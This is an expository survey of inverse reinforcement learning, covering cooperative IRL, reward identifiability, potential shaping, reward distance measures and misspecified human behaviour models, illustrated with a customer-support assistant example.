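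A dialogue system has an advantage here, because its operator can deliberately change how it behaves. If the appointment system accepted Monday 30% of the time in one version, 50% in a second and 70% in a third, the user would propose Tuesday to the first two and Monday to the third. The operator could then infer from the log that the user values Tuesday between 0.5 and 0.7 times as much as Monday, and therefore prefers Monday.

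### When both sides want what the person wants

Many systems exist to help the person whose reward is unknown. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot that share a single reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Because both players receive the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human to teach it.

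Treating the interaction as a cooperative game avoids a mistake that a simple use of IRL would make. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer a reward for drinking coffee and then try to drink coffee itself. In the cooperative game, it aims to get the person coffee. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) similarly points out that good cooperation may require the two partners to do entirely different things. For example, a support assistant that imitated its customers would ask questions instead of answering them.

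The second difference from ordinary IRL is that the person may behave differently because they are being observed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person who values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$ makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples.

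A robot that expects this behaviour, and initially considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely, would infer from two staples that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an ordinary IRL method would take that action to mean that the person is exactly indifferent.

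Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task, where the robot inferred the reward with maximum-entropy IRL. The expert demonstration went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, while the instructive one visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the instructive demonstrations led the robot to a more accurate estimate of the reward and better performance. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. If that applies to dialogue, a user who corrects an assistant that remembers corrections may be trying to improve later answers. A system that judges the current mistake's importance by the user's effort would then overestimate it.

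Solving such a game is easier than solving most games with private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it reduces to a POMDP whose hidden state includes $\theta$, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But each action in this POMDP must specify what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. With three human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways to do this. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by exploiting the human's knowledge of everything relevant. Their method also works when the human isn't perfectly rational. It let them solve larger problems, in which the simulated human taught the robot and the robot interpreted the human's actions as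 teaching.

Two assumptions limit how far this applies to real assistants. The optimal solution requires the human and the robot to follow a plan agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is impossible to arrange with people. The game also assumes that the robot and the human share the same reward. If a company rewards its assistant for keeping refunds low, the game is general-sum again, and a customer has good reason to hide how small a refund they would accept.

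### From simulated games to people

The multi-agent method in *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward for each player from a fixed set of recordings, without needing a simulator or a transition model. It estimates the long-term consequences of each player's actions, averaging over what that player expects the others to do, and then finds the reward weights that make the recorded actions look better than the alternatives.

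In one simulated game, players could collect gems worth 1 each or cooperate to collect one worth 6. Players following the policies learned by this method earned an average of 2.95 each. The recorded experts averaged 3.58, and players following policies from two earlier methods averaged 2.59 and 0.52. When movements were continuous, the correlation between inferred and true rewards in the three test games ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, depending on the game and the player's role.

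Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to reach the same place together to earn a reward. The inferred rewards depended mainly on location for the leaders and on closeness to their partner for the followers. The method is meant to separate what an animal wants from what it expects others to do, but it assumes that each animal predicts its partner correctly. A follower that misjudged its partner would appear to want something different.

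Some multi-agent work involves people or realistic settings. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) studies how people walk through crowded public spaces, to help robots move among them. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) infers weights on features such as risk and comfort, and applies the approach to simulated traffic. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), a learner infers another player's reward while playing with it. None of these studies uses human dialogue, and no other published multi-agent IRL work appears to.

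*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes about 5,000 negotiations in which pairs of online workers divided books, hats and balls. The researchers who collected them gave each worker private values for the items, always adding up to 10 for the whole set. A multi-agent method could infer those values from what the workers said and accepted, and anyone could check its answers against the assigned values. *Iterative Policy Optimization* instead uses the values as a given reward for training a negotiating system. *IB-RL* (2026) also gives its negotiating agents their own values, and tells them to work out their partner's preferences from the conversation. A method that tried to recover the workers' values would face an ambiguity in every deal, since a person who settles for one hat may want the hat or may expect the partner to refuse anything better.

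## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Many reward functions would fit even an endless log of one customer's sessions with an assistant that never changes. Identifiability is the extent to which behaviour data can single out one reward function. It depends on the data and the behaviour model, so a better algorithm for fitting the reward can't improve it. Some of the reward functions that fit a log differ only in ways that never affect the predicted behaviour, while others lead to opposite predictions as soon as the company changes the assistant.

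The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. A reward of $c$ at every step forever has the same effect, because every policy is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$. However, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that adding a constant is harmless only when something controls the length of an episode. In the support example, adding 3 raises the reward for a follow-up from −1 to 2 and the reward for leaving with a solved problem from 10 to 13. Asking questions forever is then worth 20, more than the 13 for leaving, so the customer should never leave.

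### Rewards that cancel along the way

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked when a designer can add rewards to guide a learner without changing which policy is best. Careless additions can lead to unwanted behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

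The solution is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. Over a session of $n$ steps, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the session ends in a state with zero potential, or never ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. All policies that start from the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

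Suppose the solved state has a potential of 20 and every other state has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a follow-up that works now has a reward of $-1 + 18 = 17$, and leaving with the problem solved has a reward of $10 - 20 = -10$. A session with one successful follow-up is worth 8 under both rewards, since $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 17 - 0.9 \times 10$. If we interpret the new reward literally, the person loves getting a solution and hates leaving with it, and we could not rule this out from any log.

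Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some environment. A researcher who studies only one environment has to allow for more changes than these, because some changes that are undetectable there would be detectable in other environments.

### Strong wants or consistent choices

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action depends on its value multiplied by the sensitivity $\alpha$. Doubling the reward doubles every value, so halving $\alpha$ at the same time leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

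The same is true of the maximum-entropy weights fitted earlier to 100 support sessions, which were 1.79 for a solution and −0.69 for a follow-up, with a sensitivity of 1. Doubled, they are $2\ln 6 = 3.58$ and $-2\ln 2 = -1.39$. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the relative likelihoods of the three kinds of session are

$$e^{0.5 \times 2\ln 6} : e^{0.5 \times (2\ln 6 - 2\ln 2)} : e^{0} \;=\; 6 : 3 : 1$$

These are the recorded proportions of sessions solved at once, solved after a follow-up and abandoned. A solution is still worth about 2.6 follow-ups, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the sensitivity, but the size of the weights does. If one group of customers has weights twice as large as another's, its members may care twice as much or choose more consistently.

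### What perfect data would leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a fully known policy under the maximum-causal-entropy model. With a sensitivity of 1, choose any function $v$ of the state and set

$$R(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Adding the discounted future value to this reward gives $Q(s,a) = \ln\pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The softened value of the state is $\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} = v(s) + \ln\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)$, because the probabilities add up to one. So $v$ is the value function for this reward, and the predicted policy $e^{Q(s,a)-v(s)}$ is $\pi$.

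Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find. The five action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers. This leaves 100 unknowns, which are the values of $v$, one for each state.

Setting $v$ to zero gives $R = \ln\pi$. This describes a customer who never thinks ahead and takes an action more often the more they like it. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a customer. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

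These formulas give one reward to each state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also lets the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If a follow-up works one time in ten, adding 9 to the reward when it works and subtracting 1 when it fails leaves the average reward unchanged, since $0.1 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The customer behaves the same way, because only the average affects the decision.

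Skalse and Abate (2024) extend this work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that under both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum-causal-entropy models, the policy determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and this kind of redistribution, provided the sensitivity is known. A wrong guess about the sensitivity also rescales the reward. All the rewards that fit therefore rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. A company that wants a simulated customer for its current assistant can use any of them.

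If people always choose optimally, much more remains open. A reward then fits whenever some function $v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big] \le v(s)$$

with equality for exactly the optimal actions. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so the log reveals which action is best but not by how much. In all but the smallest environments, rewards that fit can disagree about the order of the remaining policies. As with players in a game, occasional mistakes would reveal more.

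### When the assistant changes

Consider a customer facing technical faults that a follow-up solves one time in ten. Asking again after the problem is solved leaves it solved. Two rewards fit this customer equally well:

| | Solution reward | Effort reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asking while the problem is open | −1 | −0.1 |
| Asking after it is solved | −1 | −2 |
| Leaving with it open | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving with it solved | 10 | 0 |

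Under the solution reward, a follow-up about an open problem is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$, compared with 0 for leaving. Once the problem is solved, asking again is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, compared with 10 for leaving. Under the effort reward, the customer doesn't care about a solution, but the gaps are the same, 0.1 and 2, so we can't distinguish the two rewards using any log from this assistant.

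If the company improves the assistant so that half of the follow-ups work, a customer with the solution reward gains at least 3.5 by asking. Under the effort reward, asking is still worth −0.1, so the customer leaves.

The effort reward comes from shaping the solution reward with a potential of 10 for the solved state and then averaging over the outcomes of each follow-up. Shaping alone would have been harmless, because the shaped reward is 8 when a follow-up works and −1 when it fails, so its average changes with the success rate. Averaging builds the old success rate into the reward, which then no longer adjusts when the odds change.

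Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change for even one state and action, two rewards that both fit the old behaviour can be as different as any two rewards can be in the new environment. In their example, someone walks on a slippery grid where a step to the right may drift diagonally. One reward favours moving right, while another penalises a straight step to the right but compensates by rewarding diagonal moves. Both give the same average reward on the slippery grid, but they favour opposite directions once the grid is no longer slippery.

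A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose a reward adds 90 for one step and subtracts 100 for the next. At a discount factor of 0.9 these cancel, since $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. At 0.8 they leave a bonus of 10, and scaling up both numbers would increase the bonus.

| Change to the reward | Behaviour models that cannot detect it | Effect once the assistant changes |
|---|---|---|
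| Multiplying it by a positive number | Optimal; the other two if the sensitivity is unknown | None on the best policy |
| Potential shaping | All three | None if the discount factor is the same |
| Moving reward between the outcomes of an action | All three | Can reverse the prediction |
| Making the worse actions better or worse, without changing which is best | Optimal | Can reverse the prediction |

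These results describe worst cases. The strongest one depends on rewards that vary with the next state, and some of the rewards it allows are bizarre. Skalse and Abate note that a method may do much better if the true reward is probably simple and the method favours simple rewards. This may not always help, because the effort reward is about as simple as the solution reward.

### An option that no customer had

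Suppose the company adds a button that transfers the customer to a human. It expects the human to solve the problem after three more customer messages, so it gives this option the features (solved 1, follow-ups 3). Under the weights fitted to the 100 sessions, the transfer scores $\ln 6 - 3\ln 2 = -0.29$, which is below the score of 0 for abandoning the session. With all four options, the model predicts that 7% of customers will choose the transfer and 9% will abandon the session.

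But nobody in the log asked more than one follow-up, so the log only supports the penalty of 0.69 for one. The penalty for three comes from assuming that each one adds the same amount. If customers dislike writing back at all but don't care how often, the transfer has a score of $\ln 6 - \ln 2 = 1.10$ and is three times as likely as giving up. Both versions of the penalty fit the 100 sessions perfectly.

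Customers may also like or dislike dealing with a human, which calls for a third feature with its own weight. That feature is zero in every recorded session, so its observed and expected averages are equal for any weight. More sessions without the button would not help determine the weight. Software may still report a weight of zero because it started there or penalises large weights, but this is not evidence that customers are indifferent to dealing with a human. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour places no limit on the rewards for transitions nobody can reach.

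### Watching people in more than one environment

The best remedy is to observe the same wants under different conditions. Suppose a customer can ask only one follow-up and chooses with a sensitivity of 1. If a follow-up costs $c$, a solution is worth $B$ and follow-ups work with probability $p$, the log odds of asking are $0.9pB - c$. A customer who asks 47.5% of the time when $p$ is 0.1 and 97.1% of the time when $p$ is 0.5 gives two equations:

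$$0.09B - c = -0.1, \qquad 0.45B - c = 3.5$$

The solution is $B = 10$ and $c = 1$. Either equation alone would fit endless combinations, including a solution worth nothing.

Cao and colleagues prove in general that records of behaviour in two environments with the same reward but different transitions or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one, both records will fit the false reward.

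In practice, the environments need to differ widely. If $p$ rose only from 0.10 to 0.11, an error of 0.05 in the difference between the two log odds would shift the estimate of $B$ by about 5.6. With the rise from 0.1 to 0.5, the same error shifts it by only 0.14.

The two records can come from different people who share a reward. Cao and colleagues, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), consider this case. A company can approximate it by randomly assigning customers to two versions of its assistant, so that the groups want roughly the same things on average. Different discount factors are harder to use, because a customer in a hurry may discount the future more heavily but may also find typing more annoying, which would change the reward too.

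Predicting behaviour in a new environment can require less than fully identifying the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across the observed environments are enough to guarantee transfer.

A known deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same throughout a session and the value of each ending is known, changes in behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. On the last turn, the customer weighs only the immediate reward and the value of the ending. The proof also requires that every state be reachable by that turn and that the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

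### Assumptions, comparisons and distributions

Researchers more often narrow the range by restricting the reward. The earlier prediction that a customer would start asking about faults once the assistant improved relied on such a restriction. The reward had a fixed penalty of 1 for a follow-up and gave a solution the same value for bills and faults, which excludes the effort reward. With two features and a known sensitivity, the 100 sessions determine both weights exactly. But the restriction may be wrong, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a reward can absorb whatever the states leave out, such as people's beliefs or the constraints they face.

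A convention can also pick one reward from those that fit the behaviour. For example, a rule that set the reward for leaving to zero would select the effort reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one convention from econometrics and one from machine learning, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule. These conventions give an estimator a definite target but add no evidence about what people want.

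Asking people to compare parts of conversations gives more information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward of every possible transition, if annotators were Boltzmann-rational with a known sensitivity. Comparisons of whole conversations would still leave some potential shaping undetected. The result depends on comparisons between pieces of very different lengths, down to a single step, which would be strange to ask of an annotator.

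When no further data are available, a researcher can keep a distribution over rewards, as Bayesian IRL does. For the transfer button, suppose the weight on dealing with a human has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the other two weights are taken as exact, the chance that a transfer scores higher than giving up is about 39%. More sessions without the button would not change this figure, because it comes entirely from the prior. It is still more useful to the company than a score of −0.29, because it shows that the question is open.

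### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. Multiplying a reward by ten can change its values a lot without changing which policies it favours. A tiny reward and its negative differ little numerically but favour opposite policies.

EPIC (Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison), published in 2021, is a distance designed for this problem. Skalse and Abate explain that it doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, and that it limits how much someone can lose by optimising one reward in place of the other. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), does depend on the environment and gives stronger guarantees. One version works as follows:

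1. Choose a reference policy $\pi$. Replace each reward with $c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$, where $V^{\pi}$ is the value of the reference policy under $R$. This removes differences due to shaping or redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero. This removes differences of scale.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

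The reference policy for the solution and effort rewards is leaving at once. When follow-ups work one time in ten, step 1 turns both rewards into −0.1 for asking about an open problem, −2 for asking after it is solved and 0 for leaving, so the distance between them is 0. When half of the follow-ups work, both rewards still give −2 for asking after the problem is solved, but for asking about an open problem the solution reward gives 3.5 and the effort reward still gives −0.1, so the distance is about 0.52.

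Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees a small worst-case loss, and that a large distance means some choice of policy would lose a lot. A distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

Researchers can use either measure to check an inferred reward only if they know the true one. They know it in simulations and in experiments like the flight-booking game, where they assigned the players' rewards. For real customers, they can only compare one inferred reward with another, and two methods may agree because they share an assumption.

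### Why good predictions do not certify a reward

A common test is to fit the reward to some of the sessions and check how well it predicts the rest. This can expose a reward that fits badly or that has fitted noise in the training data. But the probability of a session depends on the reward only through the policy, so rewards with the same policy get the same score on every session from the same system. The solution and effort rewards would get equal scores no matter how many sessions the company set aside. The taxi drivers' reward predicted routes well on the existing roads of Pittsburgh, but many other rewards would have predicted them equally well.

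Cao and colleagues connect this to a 1976 warning by the economist Robert Lucas. People adjust their decisions when a government changes its rules, so a pattern estimated under the old rules may not hold under the new ones.

As a harder test, the company could fit its rewards only to sessions from before the improvement and use them to predict what customers do afterwards. In the version with one follow-up, the effort reward predicts that 47.5% of customers will still ask about faults, while the solution reward predicts 97.1%, so a few new sessions would be enough to distinguish them. A reward could pass this test and still be wrong about the transfer button, which neither version had.

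## When users do not choose as the model assumes

Even a correct behaviour model can leave several rewards consistent with the data. If the model is misspecified, meaning that the behaviour a researcher assumes doesn't match how people actually choose, inference can rule out the true reward and assign high confidence to another. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from people differ observably from data generated under the standard models. They don't expect anyone to write an error-free behaviour model, except perhaps in narrow domains.

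The fitting procedure does not reveal when the model of how users choose is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's actual reward.

### Customers who never saw the follow-up box

The maximum-entropy fit to the 100 support sessions gave follow-ups a weight of −0.69, as if customers disliked asking them. But the fit assumed every customer knew they could ask one. If half of them never noticed the box for typing a follow-up, the negative weight could reflect that rather than dislike.

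All 30 sessions with a follow-up must then come from the 50 informed customers, so 60% of that group asked a follow-up question. Customers who didn't ask either had the problem solved at once or gave up. Under the model, the ratio between these two outcomes is the same in both groups, so in each it equals the overall ratio of 60 to 10, or 6 to 1.

| | Solved at once | Solved after a follow-up | Abandoned |
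|---|---|---|---|
| Informed customers | 34.3% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Uninformed customers | 85.7% | Not available to them | 14.3% |
| All customers | 60% | 30% | 10% |

A solution still has a weight of $\ln 6 = 1.79$. But among customers who had the choice, sessions with a follow-up are now 1.75 times as common as sessions solved at once, so a follow-up has a weight of $\ln 1.75 = +0.56$. Taken literally, this positive weight means that customers like asking follow-ups. If the company adds the button that transfers people to a human after three more messages, the first fit predicts that 7% will use it, and the second predicts that 65% of the informed group will.

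If a share $q$ of customers knew about follow-ups, the weight is

$$\theta_2 = \ln\frac{0.35}{q - 0.3}$$

It is −0.54 if 90% knew, zero if 65% knew, and positive below that. Every value of $q$ above 0.3 fits the log perfectly, so more sessions of the same kind can't identify the right one. The company could instead run an experiment in which it tells a random group of new customers that they can ask follow-ups. If everyone already knew, 30% of the group would still ask, but if half didn't know, the share would rise to 60%.

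*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies cases where the researcher is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. Some of these errors are harmless and others do great damage.

The opposite problem arises when people know something that the log leaves out. A customer who sees a notice about a network fault on the company's website may sensibly close the chat, but in the log they will seem to have given up. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) warns that such gaps make good decisions look poor, for example in medical records. Its method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. The result can suggest what to check, but it can't prove that anything was missing, since the person may have made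 a mistake.

People also overlook things that are in plain view. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers simulated drivers with limited attention, who may drive over a patch of ice because they don't notice it. Ordinary IRL assumes that they saw everything, so the paper lets it explain their routes by adding a bonus for driving over ice. A reward with that bonus may fit the routes well, but it would be dangerous to use in a self-driving car.

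People also learn, but according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that allowed for human error mostly assumed that a person's policy stays the same over time. Such a method would treat a customer who discovers the follow-up box in their third session as having an inconsistent attitude to follow-ups.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both the behaviour model and the reward. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, mistakes included. Even a perfect log reveals only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

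For any reward whatever, some planner produces the recorded policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Several other explanations fit the customer who persists over bills and gives up on faults:

| What the customer wants | How the customer plans |
|---|---|
| Solutions, for as little effort as possible | Well |
| Nothing | Acts this way regardless of what they want |
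| To ask about bills and to leave when there is a fault, each for its own sake | Takes the most rewarding action now |
| To avoid doing either of those things | Takes the least rewarding action now |
| Unsolved problems and wasted effort | As badly as possible |

All five predict the same actions. If the behaviour model were known to be correct, watching the customer use several versions of the assistant would narrow down the reward. When the model is unknown, it may not help, because someone who wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible acts like a sensible customer in every version. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a system adopts to serve the person, its loss under some reward that fits the log is at least half the largest possible loss.

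Most people would say that the first explanation is obviously the simplest. The main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't favour it, at least when measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The argument goes like this:

1. Any pair that fits also describes the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. So no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself.
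2. The three explanations in the middle of the table need only the policy and a few extra instructions. They are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing the true explanation takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that a realistic account of a person is much longer than the shortest possible one. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves. The researchers call this claim about length a conjecture. It may be wrong, because the shortest description of someone's behaviour might happen to depend on what they want. Even then, the true explanation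 would be only as short as the degenerate ones.

Two of the premises are more open to challenge. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result is false in some contrived languages. They require a "reasonable" language, one that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as picking the largest item in a list. Even in such a language, explanations that are "about as simple" can differ greatly in probability, because the usual formal version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs added ten bits, the reversed explanation would be about a thousand times less likely than the true one. But the size and even the direction of that gap would depend on the choice of language, which has nothing to do with the customer.

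The argument also allows any planner, including one that ignores what the person wants. A researcher could require that people with different wants share the same planner. This excludes the planner that always returns one policy, since customers behave differently from each other. It doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, because everyone could share a planner that acts against what they want.

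So some assumption has to come from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and note that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. One is that people are usually not trying to fail, which removes the reversed explanation. Known biases can supply others. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate how long tasks take, so a missed deadline needn't mean that someone wanted to miss it.

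Information about how a person decides can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that probably wins, and she stays in even though Bob is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Both explanations fit the same action, though the rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, provided we knew what its variables stood for. A company can't inspect its customers this way. It can ask them how they decide, but treating their answers as honest and accurate is another assumption about how people behave.

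Every IRL method relies on an assumption about people that researchers can't justify from the log, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. This doesn't mean that inferred rewards are usually wrong.

### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition. Let $f$ be the assumed rule from rewards to policies and $g$ the rule people actually follow. With unlimited data, a method settles on a reward $R_H$ that satisfies $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The error is harmless if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, for instance because both rank all policies in the same order. Provided that $f$ would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, this happens exactly when

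$$g = f \circ t$$

where $t$ is a change that turns every reward into an equivalent one. In other words, people can depart from the model as long as they act the way the model says someone with an equivalent reward would act. If equivalent rewards must rank all policies in the same order, Skalse and Abate prove, $t$ can only rescale the reward, shape it with a potential or move it between the outcomes of an action.

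A wrong sensitivity passes this test because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact. It also shows that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the aim of the task, the reward learned from them transfers to new environments about as well as their own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error.

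Assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a customer can either leave, which is worth 0, or ask one follow-up question, which has a reward of $-1$ and leads to a solution half the time. The solution is worth 10 but comes one step later, and the customer's discount factor is 0.2. Asking is then worth $-1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0$, the same as leaving, so a Boltzmann-rational customer asks half the time. A researcher who observes this but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 solves $0.9 \times 0.5 \times B = 1$ and concludes that a solution is worth about 2.2 instead of 10.

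Suppose the company considers a form that takes three times the effort of a follow-up but always works. With the inferred reward, the form is worth $-3 + 0.9 \times 2.2 = -1$, so the company drops it. With the true reward and the same discount factor, it is worth 6. The model correctly predicts that this customer wouldn't fill in the form, because at a discount of 0.2 it is worth −1 to them too. Which value the company should use depends on whether the customer's impatience is a mistake or something to respect, and observing behaviour can't settle that. Behaviour could still show that the model's discount factor is wrong if some solutions took longer to arrive. A solution two steps away is worth $0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$ to the customer, but $0.81 \times 2.2 = 1.8$ under the model.

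The condition is strict because a reward that ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order fails it, just like one that ranks all policies backwards. In their longer paper on identifiability and misspecification, Skalse and Abate therefore also give conditions based on distances between rewards.

### How much damage a small error can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour gives a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error as the divergence between the choices it predicts and the person's real choices.

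Their first result is that a small error in the behaviour model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, for any behaviour model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this human was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unusual demonstrations.

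For example, suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward determines whether they like high or low numbers. They pick 0.9, so the researcher infers that they like high numbers. But suppose people who like low numbers are a billion times likelier than the model says to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, this quirk affects fewer than one choice in a million, so the model is almost perfect. Yet the one recorded choice falls inside the interval, which makes it overwhelming evidence that the person likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, which seems right, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data happen to fall.

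Their second answer is more hopeful. Suppose the log probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward weights, under both the model and the person's real behaviour. Roughly, this means that once raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more won't make them choose vanilla. Then

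$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\tilde{\theta}$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true weights, $D$ is the average divergence over the states people visit, and $c$ measures how strong the concavity is. Improving the behaviour model therefore lowers the limit on the error. The left side is a squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

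The guarantee can be weak. In the 100 sessions, the wrong assumption about awareness produces a divergence of only about 0.18, but it changes the weight on a follow-up by 1.25 and reverses its sign. For comparison, a model that predicts a 90–10 split when people choose evenly has a divergence of about 0.5. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular biases, but these bounds are very loose. With two actions, rewards up to 10, and discount factors of 0.8 for the person and 0.9 for the model, the bound is 200.

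The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In small grid worlds, simulated people either discounted future rewards too heavily or underestimated the chance of slipping off course. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engine or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward rose smoothly as the bias grew.

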